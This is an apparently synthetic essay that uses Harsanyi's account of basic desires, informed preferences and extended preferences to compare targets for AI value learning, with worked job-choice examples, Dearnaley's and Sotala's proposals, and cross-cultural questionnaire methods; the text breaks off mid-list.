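# Basic desires and extended preferences as targets for learning human values

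## What Harsanyi meant by desires, informed preferences and extended preferences

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from what they do, say or approve of, and then act on it. It is meant to address an old problem in programming, which is that a machine does what its code specifies, and the code may fit its makers' intentions badly. Nate Soares described the problem this way in a technical report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). Two methods are common. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for the reward function (a way of scoring outcomes) that the behaviour would serve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's outputs, and developers train a reward model on those judgements and use its scores to train the system further.

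Behaviour and feedback are only evidence, though, and a designer has to decide what they are evidence of. This decision matters most where data are missing. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) remarks that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show it. To respect that wish, a system must learn what explains his behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that no proposal for value learning had yet satisfactorily defined the values to be learned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. More data can help with the epistemic problem but cannot settle the normative one. Researchers often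 leave the target unspecified. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that they rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and that they often mention desires and intentions as possible goals too.

Economists and philosophers have long argued over what should count as making a person better off, a version of the normative problem that has nothing to do with machines. John Harsanyi, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave his answer in a working paper of December 1992, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He starts from the utility function, an assignment of numbers to alternatives that represents a person's preferences. If *u* is Ana's utility function, then *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when Ana prefers A to B. A person has a utility function only if their preferences are regular enough. Greaves and Lederman (2016),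 in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, imagine someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. This person has no utility function, because the number assigned to ice cream would have to be greater than itself. Harsanyi notes that economists could do without utility functions and talk about preferences alone, though less conveniently. He disagrees with other theorists about which facts about a person the numbers should represent.

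Utilitarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries defined utility as happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. Harsanyi thinks this misdescribes what people want. In his view, they want to actually have money, success and other people's love, not just the illusion of having them, even one they could never detect. Parents who make sacrifices for their children aim mainly at the children's happiness, even if they also get satisfaction from helping. Modern economists replaced happiness with preferences, which are practical to use because people reveal them in their choices. Harsanyi agrees with this change but thinks economists have used the wrong preferences in ethics and welfare economics.

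### Desires and preferences

Harsanyi uses "desire" for any favourable attitude, or "pro-attitude", toward a single object, and "preference" for a ranking of two objects. Greaves and Lederman put the same contrast in logical terms, describing desire as a relation between a person and one thing, and preference as a relation between a person and two. Harsanyi defines desires in terms of preferences, so "Jack desires A" means that Jack prefers having A to not having it. Preferences can't be defined in terms of desires, because they contain information about Jack's priorities that his individual desires do not.

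One might conclude that desires are dispensable. Harsanyi keeps them because he thinks that they display a regularity which preferences lack: human beings seem to have much the same basic desires. His list has a dozen entries. People want

- material comfort, with physical and economic security
- freedom to run their own lives
- good health
- work that suits their abilities and interests
- the chance to develop those abilities further
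- deep personal relations, in love, marriage and friendship
- children, and to be good parents to them
- knowledge, and an understanding of the world and their place in it
- beauty, in nature and in art
- the ordinary pleasures of life
- some worthwhile accomplishment
- conduct that agrees with their own basic moral values.

Harsanyi expanded the list from a shorter one of "good things" in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He introduces it with "such as", so he does not claim it is complete. The entries are also broad. "Worthwhile accomplishments of some kind" covers both building a cathedral and growing a vegetable garden, and people can agree more easily on that broad description than on the value of either example.

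Harsanyi says that people share the same basic desires, though the strength of these desires varies considerably from person to person. Preferences vary more. Two people who both want suitable work may prefer very different jobs, and two people who both want a career and a family may divide their time between them very differently. Harsanyi keeps this contrast in the abstract of the journal version, *Utilities, preferences, and substantive goods* (1996, *Social Choice and Welfare*), where he says that people's basic desires are much the same but their preferences are often very different.

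Harsanyi attributes people's shared basic desires to a common human nature and the biological and psychological needs that go with it. He uses this explanation to argue against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that things such as friendship and knowledge are "substantive goods" and that people desire them because they understand that they are good. Harsanyi thinks they are good because people desire them. He argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who did not want company and could not enjoy it, even if they understood how useful an ally can be. For him, then, the list of basic desires describes what human beings are like, and their goods follow from that. The same goods need not hold for every rational creature. A system that learned the list would be learning a claim about the human species that can be checked against evidence.

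### Actual, mistaken and informed preferences

A person's actual preferences are the ones they show in their choices and statements. Some of these rest on errors. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medication B because he believes it is the best treatment. But B does nothing against his type of pneumonia, and the drug he needs is A. Informed preferences are those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, so Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi calls an actual preference "mistaken" when it disagrees with the informed one, as Ron's preference for B does. An actual preference that agrees with the informed one also counts as informed, so a well-informed person's actual and informed preferences may be largely the same.

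Harsanyi proposes that, in ethics and welfare economics, Ron's utility function should represent his informed preferences. Ron's well-being is then the degree to which his life satisfies them.

Several refinements show how much the word "informed" has to carry.

Harsanyi's correction applies to a person's factual mistakes, not to their values. He imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and who picks history. An observer may say that Peter has chosen wrongly because he has misjudged his talents, the job market, or how long his interest in history will last. The observer may not say that he has chosen wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject, if Peter has no wish to be guided by that standard. Harsanyi gives the moral reason that it would be an imposition to make a competent adult live by someone else's values. He considers it more fundamental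 that nobody has shown what a rational argument for the superiority of the outsider's standard would look like.

Harsanyi excludes some apparent preferences as "spurious" before considering whether they are informed. In his view, a compulsive hand-washer acts against his own deeper preferences, and a person who has talked himself into liking something fashionable does not really prefer it. Excluding such preferences takes a different kind of judgement from assessing whether they are informed, because one has to decide whether a strange preference is a symptom or just unusual.

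Informed preferences also depend on describing the alternatives properly. The philosopher James Griffin had raised the case of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Does his informed preference favour caviar now? Harsanyi answers that the man has an informed preference for caviar eaten with a trained palate but none for caviar eaten with an untrained one. This seems right, and it implies more generally that a preference can be partly about the condition of the person who undergoes the outcome.

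Finally, nobody has "all relevant information." Harsanyi concedes in a note that anyone judging Ron's informed preferences must rely on their own best information, which may contain errors, so two observers with different information will reach different answers. Ron, consulting only his own beliefs, will find that his informed preferences are the same as his actual ones. This is a problem for any system meant to learn a person's informed preferences by asking them.

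Harsanyi treats actual desires and actual preferences as directly observable, though he thinks that people's choices do not always show what they really prefer. He calls both informed desires and informed preferences "theoretical constructs" because they belong to hypothetical conditions. The contrast between basic desires and informed preferences is therefore not simply one between what is observable and what is hidden. A person's informed preferences can only be inferred, using their other preferences and those of people who know more.

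The claim that basic desires are shared is of yet another type. It is a generalisation about human beings, which no one can observe directly as one observes Jack reaching for a cigarette. Harsanyi calls it an important empirical fact, but his paper contains only a list and no data, such as a survey or a comparison of cultures. The generalisation may well be true. It is plausible enough that few readers will question it, and his argument against Scanlon needs only something close to it. But anyone who means to build a system on it will need evidence from elsewhere.

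### Extended alternatives and extended preferences

Even if everyone's preferences were fully informed, people would still differ. Harsanyi points out that correct information is the same for everybody, so any remaining differences must come from personal attitudes shaped by innate drives, life experience and social influences. Each person then has their own ranking, and we can't tell from Ana's ranking how her situation compares with Ben's. We would like to have that comparison when making decisions that affect both of them.

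Harsanyi makes this comparison by enlarging the set of things that a person ranks. Let A<sub>i</sub> be the objective position of individual *i*, including income, health, family and work. Let P<sub>i</sub> be *i*'s personal attitudes, including *i*'s preferences. The pair (A<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>i</sub>) is an extended alternative. To compare individuals *i* and *j*, he proposes, one should try to imagine being in *i*'s position with *i*'s attitudes, do the same for *j*, and then ask which of (A<sub>i</sub>, P<sub>i</sub>) and (A<sub>j</sub>, P<sub>j</sub>) one would rather face. The person making the comparison must set aside their own attitudes as far as possible. For example, someone considering a monk's life should ignore their own envy or dread of its quiet, because the pair already includes how the monk feels about quiet. Harsanyi would have preferred to derive both people's levels of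 satisfaction from the laws of psychology, but he judged those laws too poorly understood and relied on empathy instead.

The 1992 paper uses the term "extended alternatives" but never "extended preferences", which is the standard name in the later literature for preferences between such alternatives. Greaves and Lederman, who trace the tradition to an article Harsanyi published in 1953, explain the idea with a restaurant example. Makena has an ordinary preference for meat over fish, and Laurence has one for fish over meat. An extended preference ranks being Makena, with Makena's preferences, and eating meat against being Laurence, with Laurence's preferences, and eating fish. Their alternatives include the person's identity, whereas Harsanyi's include only position and attitudes. In both versions a single ranking runs across people as well as outcomes, so it has the right form for interpersonal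 comparisons, though Greaves and Lederman end up doubting that it can supply acceptable ones.

Another of their examples, with an addition, shows how much informed and extended preferences differ. Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train. He would otherwise rather stay at home longer, but he prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past six because he believes he must leave at six to catch the train. In fact, half past six is early enough, so his informed preference is to leave then. A timetable and a map are enough to work this out.

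Now add a neighbour, Ben, who is catching the same train and also knows the facts. A friend can drive one of them at half past six; the other has to take a bus at six. Both men have the same informed preference, for the car, and no further fact about trains or roads will decide between them. If their friend Clara wants to know which of them would be worse off on the bus, she has to compare being on the bus with Ahmed's attitudes, which include a strong wish to see his daughter before bedtime, and being on the bus with Ben's, which include a fondness for station cafés. Her ranking of those two alternatives is an extended preference. It belongs to Clara, whereas the informed preferences belong to Ahmed and Ben, and if she goes wrong it will be through misunderstanding one of the men and not through misreading a timetable. (To say who would *lose more* by taking the bus, she would have to compare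 differences between alternatives too, and a bare ranking does not give her those.)

Informed and extended preferences are still connected. Harsanyi says in a note that by the satisfaction people derive from their positions he means informed satisfaction, the degree to which a position satisfies informed preferences. Someone must therefore correct Ahmed's beliefs about the train before Clara can make her comparison.

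### Three candidate targets

Most current training targets what people say or click when asked to judge an output. In Harsanyi's terms, these are actual preferences, not basic desires, informed preferences or extended preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that developers have substituted preferences for values, and traces this to the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

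Developers' statements of intent range more widely. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, directs the model to attend to and balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance on the model that the user "would endorse on reflection", which is close to an informed preference, although reflecting is different from being informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) states the general difficulty that if preferences exist at several layers, it is unclear which layer has authority.

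de Font-Reaulx ends his paper with a case on which Harsanyi's candidates come apart. A man values smoking because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and he would not smoke otherwise. Should an AI system help him to smoke? If the system's target is basic desires, it has an answer to the question of what sorts of thing people want, and it will know that he wants health and also the ordinary pleasures of life. If the target is informed preferences, the question is what this man would choose if he knew the facts, and the example itself supplies the answer: he would not smoke. Extended preferences have no bearing on the case until a second person enters it, say a flatmate who cannot stand the smoke. Then somebody has to ask which of the two is worse off, the smoker without his cigarettes or the flatmate with them, each with his own attitudes, and neither man's informed preferences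 contain the answer.

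## What a system that knew only people's basic desires could decide

A system that knew only the smoker's basic desires could not yet act for him, because it would not know whether he puts health or pleasure first when he can't have both. Harsanyi rejected the idea of measuring how strong each desire is and letting the stronger one win, because he thought "stronger" was ambiguous exactly where it matters.

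### What makes one desire stronger than another

Harsanyi asks whether one could define "Jack prefers A to B" as "Jack's desire for A is stronger than his desire for B". He finds that the second statement can mean at least three things:

- Jack feels the desire for A more intensely.
- If he had to choose, Jack would rather satisfy his desire for A.
- The desire for A is more effective, in that Jack will actually go after A when he has to choose.

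Jack is a heavy smoker. After much thought, he decides that the pleasure is not worth the risk to his health, so, unlike the smoker in de Font-Reaulx's case, he understands the facts. He still gives in to most of his urges to smoke. Let A be quitting and B be continuing to smoke. His desire for B is more effective, since he keeps smoking, and he may well feel it more intensely too. Yet he says he would much prefer to quit, and he has asked a doctor for help, which Harsanyi accepts as a sign that he is sincere. His desire for A is therefore stronger only in the second sense.

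Only that sense matches preference, but it can't be used to define preference. We can learn that Jack's desire for A is stronger in this sense only by learning that he prefers A to B, so the definition would be circular. Harsanyi grants that one could build a person's priorities into the definition of their desires, but this would only bring in preferences under another name. For the same reason, nobody can derive a utility function from desires. To say that Jack gets more utility from A than from B, we must already know that he would rather be in situation A. Harsanyi complains that distinguished philosophers, including Parfit, write about "desire" theories of utility as if this problem did not exist.

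His argument is about definitions, and an engineer might need only a good estimate of preference. For most choices, intensity, effectiveness and preference agree. Someone who craves coffee in the morning usually prefers to have it and gets it. But addicts are not the only exceptions. Sotala describes a test in which children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five and get the two. Anyone who took the pointing as a preference would conclude that they like having fewer treats. A system that went by Jack's cravings or his shopping would offer him a cigarette.

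Harsanyi also describes how people form a considered preference. When someone compares two concerts, they have views about which features are worth having, such as the quality of the music or the chance to meet friends, and beliefs about how far each concert has those features. These usually give them some reasons for choosing one concert and some for choosing the other, so they must also decide which reasons matter more. A list of basic desires helps only to identify features that people care about, and leaves out how they weigh their reasons.

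### The same desires with different priorities

Suppose Ana and Ben are each choosing among three jobs, and only two basic desires matter, one for suitable work and one for family life. Each job has a score out of ten for each desire. Ana gives work a weight of 0.7 and family 0.3, and Ben's weights are the reverse. A job's overall score for Ana is the sum of its two scores multiplied by her weights. Job A scores 8 for work and 3 for family, so its overall score for her is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5.

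| Job | Work | Family | Ana's total | Ben's total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Ana and Ben have the same two desires and agree on the facts about every job, but Ana should take A and Ben should take B. A system that knew only their desires couldn't tell them apart. If it gave the desires equal weight, it would recommend B to both, and Ana would end up in a job she ranks below A.

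The system can rule out C without any weights, because C is worse than both A and B on both counts. The choice between A and B depends on the weight *w* that a person gives to work. A's total is 3 + 5*w* and B's is 8 − 4*w*, so A scores higher when *w* is greater than 5/9. With equal weights, B scores slightly higher.

Equal weights are not neutral either. If someone scores work out of twenty but still scores family out of ten, A becomes (16, 3) and B becomes (8, 8). Equal weights now favour A by 9.5 to 8, although nothing about the jobs or the people has changed. Work and family have no natural common unit, so whoever picks the units is in effect picking the weights.

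The example also makes the system's task easier in two ways. First, it assumes that Ana and Ben would score the work in each job alike, but two people who both want suitable work may score it differently. Suppose job C is in a plant nursery and Ben loves plants. He might give its work a 9, in which case C would no longer score lower on both measures and the system couldn't exclude it for him.

Second, the example has only two desires. If scores on different desires were independent, the chance that one of two options would win on every desire would be 1 in 2 with two desires, but only 1 in 2,048 with the twelve on Harsanyi's list. Real scores are not independent, since a war or a famine damages nearly everything on the list at once. A system that knew only the basic desires would therefore be good at recognising disasters but poor at ordinary choices, in which each option is usually better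 on some desires.

### Evolved values as the target

The ability to recognise disasters is very valuable in a system powerful enough to cause them. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) proposes a target with roughly this strength and weakness. Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, published the post in December 2025 under the name RogerDearnaley on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI alignment.

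Dearnaley imagines AI systems that already want to learn human values and ask their makers what the phrase means. One long-standing answer, coherent extrapolated volition, is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley finds this too vague to start from, since nobody knows whether the extrapolation would reach a single result. He would tell the systems that human values are the evolved adaptations that humans, as a social animal, have about which outcomes they prefer. His examples include flowers, parks, temperatures around 75°F, truth, beauty and freedom within certain limits, as well as the compromises that allow people to live together. A person may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but people have also evolved a sense of fairness that limits what that person may take.

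This definition is attractive because it comes with a scientific theory meant to explain why people value what they do and to predict when their values will misfire. Dearnaley admits that the theory is immature and that one might call much of current evolutionary psychology "plausible just-so-hypotheses". He claims only to have defined what a value learner should look for and named the field to look in.

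He also acknowledges that the definition leaves some things undecided. In his view, our evolved moral intuitions are much weaker than a utility function. They give an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A utility function is compatible with the ordering if it gives *x* a higher number than *y* whenever the ordering ranks *x* above *y*. Many different functions are compatible, but the utility function of a machine that cares only about making paperclips is not. He proposes that an aligned AI should have one of the compatible functions.

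In the job example, the partial ordering puts A and B above C but does not rank A against B. It is compatible with Ana's utility function, Ben's, and the one with equal weights, so a system could meet Dearnaley's condition and still make Ana's decisions according to Ben's priorities. The condition excludes terrible targets, but someone still has to choose among the rest. Dearnaley regards this freedom as room for good design. That is reasonable for his main example, how societies balance individual rights against group cohesion, where he expects different answers to suit different circumstances. But Ana already has an answer about her own career, and a designer should not replace it with a different one.

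In the comments under the post, Dearnaley says that his definition covers only the values on which the great majority agree, but he allows for one extension. If people who grew up when their society seemed to be in danger reliably gave more weight to social cohesion, this tendency might be an adaptation, and the shared target would then include a conditional rule about how to weigh cohesion. That would bring some priorities back into the target, but only those that vary in such a regular way. It seems unlikely to help with Ana and Ben, unless their difference over work and family also followed some rule about their upbringing.

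He thinks the ordering is very clear in some cases. Killing all the humans is almost as bad as an outcome can be, and it can't be undone. He concludes that a system should take great care over irreversible choices and should treat survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one. This also makes the target rank survival above the rest, which is probably the priority people disagree about least.

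### Basic desires as a starting point

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) had already suggested using biology to describe human values, but only as a starting point for a learning program. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning has to begin with a rough assumption about the kind of values to look for, and Sarma and Hay propose basing it on research into the emotions that humans share with other mammals. According to *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, the proposal relies on seven systems described by Panksepp and Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In this view, human values are the product of these mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

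The hoped-for benefit, according to a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), is that a more accurate initial picture of someone's goals may allow a system to learn from fewer examples. The two jobs show how this could work. Suppose the system sees Ana choose A over B. If it has no idea what people want from jobs, it has learned one fact about two jobs. If it assumes that she is weighing work against family, it has learned that her *w* is greater than 5/9. Now she gets two new offers, D with scores of (9, 2) and E with scores of (5, 6). D has the higher total whenever *w* is greater than 1/2, so the system can predict that she will take D, although it has never seen her consider either job. (Ben's choice of B shows only that his *w* is below 5/9, which makes E likely for him but does not guarantee it.)

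So the shared desires don't contain Ana's priorities, but they make them much easier to learn. This seems a better argument for basic desires than the claim that they could be the whole target. But if Ana took A because it was near the sea, and the system doesn't consider that desire, it will draw a wrong conclusion about her attitude to her family and apply it to every later choice.

The right starting list therefore matters a great deal, and there is no agreement on one. Turchin and Denkenberger like the idea of a starting point that researchers could learn from animals, but they find the choice of seven systems somewhat arbitrary and ask why one should start from mammals rather than apes or vertebrates. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* acknowledges major controversies in the underlying fields, and *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) presents the three-part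 division as one possibility among others, which a system would refine through observation and contact with people. Rage, lust and play are also very different from the "worthwhile accomplishments" on Harsanyi's list. Sarma and Hay rely on cognition and culture to account for that gap, and these are presumably the source of much of the difference between one person's values and another's.

### How shared rewards become individual values

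Sotala tries to describe this development, starting from the fact that animals can't observe their own evolutionary fitness and so can't pursue it directly. Evolution can only make them find certain things rewarding. He takes the formal version from work by Singh and colleagues. An agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e* and produces a history *h*, which a fitness function *F* scores as *F*(*h*). The optimal reward function maximizes the expected *F*(*h*) over the range of environments. In one of their simulations, agents couldn't increase their fitness in the first half of their lives, but the optimal reward function still rewarded them for practising simple skills they would need later. Sotala sees this as a reason why humans enjoy play and exploration for their own sake.

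He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations in themselves. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that goes with a concept. Harsanyi noticed a similar process, which he called "transmutation". For example, an engineering student who learns mathematics because he needs it for calculations may end up loving it. Both accounts explain how people with much the same drives could develop different preferences by leading different lives.

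A value learner built on this definition would first map a person's sources of reward. Sotala's candidates are food and pain, the emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness that some psychologists consider universal. The learner would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use that map to rank outcomes.

Learning people's basic desires is worth the trouble because a record of preferences doesn't cover new situations, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example also shows. Sotala's example is from American law, which used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and travel gained a great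 deal. A system that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked that out, since it would not have known what they wanted the ownership for. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Harsanyi's argument that a system can do without desires, because although preferences settle the choices they cover, desires help to extend them to choices nobody has yet faced.

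The difficult step is the last one, from feelings to a ranking. A system that ranked outcomes by the strength of the attached feelings would be using "stronger" in the first of Harsanyi's senses, and it could go wrong about Jack. Sotala makes some allowance for such cases by distinguishing the brain processes behind "liking" something from those behind "wanting" it. He concentrates on liking because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it would not help if Jack likes his cigarettes. He also suggests that an addict's wish to quit could appear as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but concedes that his framework does not fully explain why people act against such wishes. He does not expect a person's values to produce a consistent ranking either. Where they conflict, the system would try to predict how the person would resolve the conflict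 on reflection. It would then be estimating the person's priorities, which the map of rewards did not contain.

### Objections to evolved values

Readers of Dearnaley's post also pointed out that some of the desires people share are unpleasant. One commenter thought ambition, hierarchy and dominance would be even more dangerous in an AI than a survival instinct. Dearnaley agreed that copying human motives into a machine is unsafe. He wants a system that endorses every human's right not to be killed but claims no such right for itself.

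This deals with the problem of copying desires, because a system can serve a person's wish for status without having one of its own. Serving everyone's desires is still a problem, because no outcome will satisfy two people who each want to dominate the other. Dearnaley could say that the evolved sense of fairness keeps such desires in check, but then the system has to weigh one evolved value against another, and the partial ordering may not determine how. Harsanyi's list avoids the problem because dominance isn't on it. He started from Parfit's list of good things, whereas nothing made natural selection favour only desires that a philosopher would approve of. Evolved desires may therefore differ considerably from basic desires in Harsanyi's sense.

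The same commenter added that people evolved to favour their own tribe and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a connected, nuclear-armed world of eight billion people, the sensible course is to treat the whole species as the tribe, and that the old instinct about the size of a tribe has become maladaptive. The commenter remarked that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying one another at the time of writing. Dearnaley's advice is surely good, but it comes from judging that the evolved desire no longer suits the circumstances, not from the desire itself.

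Another reader made this point about the whole proposal, arguing that if evolved values need adjusting for a world unlike the one they evolved in, the proposal looks like a version of coherent extrapolated volition, not an alternative to it. Dearnaley already partly admits this in the post. People evolved to love sugar and fat, and now some of them get diabetes. He expects AI systems to consider whether to respect the appetite as it is, respect the appetite people would have if evolution had caught up, or just develop better weight-loss drugs. He observes that societies leave people alone when little is at stake and turn to warnings and social pressure as the stakes rise, and that most people want this because they don't want to die. In his reply to the reader, he argued that the willingness to revise one's values is itself an evolved adaptation, and he conceded that his title had oversimplified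 the contrast. With that concession, the target includes a judgement about when to override shared desires as well as the desires themselves, much like the judgement Jack made about his cigarettes.

One might also doubt that a value's evolutionary origin counts in its favor. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how alignment is affected by arguments that challenge values on the basis of their evolutionary origins. The general idea is that natural selection would have given us whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. This is a worry only if values can be correct or incorrect independently of whether people hold them.

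### Scanlon and the source of value

Scanlon thought there was. Harsanyi reports that Scanlon, too, took his examples of substantive goods from Parfit's list, so Harsanyi and Scanlon largely agree about which things are good. They disagree about whether people desire these things because they are good, as Scanlon held, or whether the things are good because people desire them.

Harsanyi agrees with Scanlon that, impulses aside, we desire a thing on the assumption that having it will be good for us. But he says we know that friends are good to have because we or other people have found that they provide company and emotional support, are fun to be with, help in practical ways and lead us to new interests. All these reasons refer to needs and interests that people already have. Even the friendship of a very fine person is worth little to us if we have nothing in common. Harsanyi adds that Scanlon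 admits he has no explanation of what makes the substantive goods valuable.

Scanlon's view fits some ordinary experience. Harsanyi describes a lonely person who sets out to make friends because they would be useful and comes to care about them for their own sake. It is natural to say that this person discovered how good friendship is, though Harsanyi can also explain the case by saying that the person's informed preferences favoured friendship from the start. The views differ about someone who knows all about friendship and still does not want it. Harsanyi would first suspect missing information, or some psychological difficulty that keeps the person from enjoying friends. If neither were true, he would have to say that friendship is not a good for this person. Scanlon could say that it is, and that the person fails to see it.

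Harsanyi's view is more convenient for a system that learns from desires. If he is right, a system that had correctly learned a person's informed desires would know which things are good for that person, though it would still need to learn their priorities. If Scanlon is right, desires are only evidence of what is good. If billions of people all want friendship because of the same evolutionary history, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, and the system would need some other way of recognising a good. Scanlon's list would also not help the system choose between jobs A and B. Harsanyi points out that Scanlon's theory provides no way to tell which of two assortments of substantive goods is more valuable or which one a rational person would prefer.

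The disagreement matters most if a system can change what people want. Sotala suggests that a person's conflicting values might settle in several ways, and that a value learner could then nudge the person towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided their existing values allow it. Suppose a lonely man consents to being nudged and stops wanting friends. On Harsanyi's view, being alone is then no longer bad for him. On Scanlon's, he is still missing something good, and he has lost the desire that might have led him to look for it.

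## Drawing up a list of basic desires and testing it across cultures

Harsanyi gave no data to support his list of basic desires. Psychologists who make such lists usually rely on questionnaires. They write many items, give them to a large group of people and look for items that people answer alike. Then they check whether people who have the things on the list are better off. The results support the idea that people in many countries want similar things, though less firmly than you might expect from the number of countries studied.

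### From a pool of questions to a list

One of the shortest lists comes from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. It has three needs: autonomy (the experience of acting willingly), relatedness (a genuine connection with other people) and competence (the feeling of being effective). *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) assembled a pool of 42 items to measure them. Seven researchers with Belgian, American or Chinese backgrounds kept 21 items from existing questionnaires and wrote another 21. Half of the items were about having a need satisfied and half about having it frustrated. The researchers switched between English, Dutch and Chinese as they wrote, to avoid items that would work in only one language.

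The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items by how strongly the answers to them correlate. For example, *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko et al., 2022) used a questionnaire with several statements about protecting oneself from dangerous people and several about looking for a partner. Suppose that people who agree with one statement about danger tend to agree with the others, but that their answers correlate only weakly with those about looking for a partner. Factor analysis would then put the two sets of statements under separate factors. Researchers name each factor after what its items have in common, such as "self-protection" for the statements about danger.

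Factor analysis can only group the items in the pool, so a questionnaire with no questions about beauty cannot reveal a desire for beauty. Researchers also tend to have a list in mind before they write their items. Chen and colleagues, for example, wrote theirs for three needs that the theory already contained. Even if factor analysis shows that the items about competence belong together, it doesn't follow that people have exactly three basic needs.

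Factor analysis can miss universal desires because it depends on differences between people. If everyone wanted clean water equally strongly, answers about water would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything, and the analysis would miss the desire. Average answers are therefore at least as important as factor analysis for finding out what people have in common.

The last step is to test whether satisfying a desire predicts well-being. If autonomy is a basic need, people who have more of it should generally be happier and less depressed, whatever their culture. But something can be good for people who don't particularly want it, so this step tests a different claim from Harsanyi's.

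### How the lists compare with Harsanyi's

Two other well-known lists are longer. The psychologist Steven Reiss listed sixteen basic desires, and Shalom Schwartz listed ten basic values, which he arranged in a circle with compatible values next to each other and competing ones opposite. Pick and colleagues used seven "fundamental social motives", which come from an evolutionary theory about the threats and opportunities our ancestors regularly faced in dealing with one another.

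| List | Examples close to Harsanyi's entries | Examples missing from Harsanyi's list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory (3 needs) | autonomy, relatedness, competence | none |
| Fundamental social motives (7) | self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, keeping a partner, care for kin | status, finding a partner |
| Schwartz (10 values) | security, self-direction, achievement | power, conformity, tradition |
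| Reiss (16 desires) | curiosity, family, independence, social contact | vengeance, order, status |

All four lists include relations with other people in some form, and most have something like Harsanyi's health or security. The lists differ mainly over desires that set people against each other, such as status, power and vengeance. Harsanyi leaves status off his list, though he knew that people want it. He gives status seeking as an example of an activity that can crowd out more valuable ones, against a person's own informed preferences. So his list, like the list of "good things" behind it, seems to be partly a selection of desires he thought worth satisfying.

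The seven social motives, in turn, don't include knowledge, beauty or worthwhile accomplishment, because the theory covers only social goals. Harsanyi himself is not entirely firm about knowledge. When he discusses science, history and philosophy, he calls intellectual activity an important good for "many human beings", which is weaker than saying that nearly everyone wants it.

Some of the agreement is also only in the wording. Harsanyi says people want freedom to control their own lives. In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, so someone who willingly lets their parents choose their career can be highly autonomous. It is less clear whether this person has the freedom on Harsanyi's list.

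The lists differ in length partly because there is no natural unit for counting desires. Pick and colleagues name seven motives but measure them with eleven scales. They divide affiliation into enjoying groups, wanting time alone and worrying about exclusion, and they divide two other motives in similar ways. One could count either seven or eleven desires using the same 66 items.

### When the same answer means different things

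Two people in different countries may both answer 5 on a seven-point scale when asked how much they want something, yet not want it equally. People in one country may avoid strong answers out of politeness, or a translator may have chosen a slightly stronger word. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups.

A simple model of an answer is

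answer = intercept + loading × desire.

The loading is how much the answer rises when the desire increases by one unit, and the intercept is the answer when the desire is zero. Suppose the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1 in country X, while the intercept is 1 and the loading is 0.6 in country Y. A desire of 5 in X produces an answer of 0 + 1 × 5 = 5.0, and a stronger desire of 6 in Y produces an answer of 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.6. Anyone who compares the answers will wrongly conclude that the person in X has the stronger desire.

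In this example, the questionnaire overstates desires in Y that are below 2.5 and understates those above it. A desire of 7, the strongest possible, comes out as 5.2. This would be especially misleading for basic desires, since people in Y would appear lukewarm about the things they want most.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps, each of which assumes the one before:

- Same structure: the same items group together in each country, so there is reason to think that they measure the same desires.
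- Same loadings: when a desire becomes stronger by one unit, the answers rise by the same amount in each country. Researchers can then compare how strongly the desire is related to other things, such as happiness.
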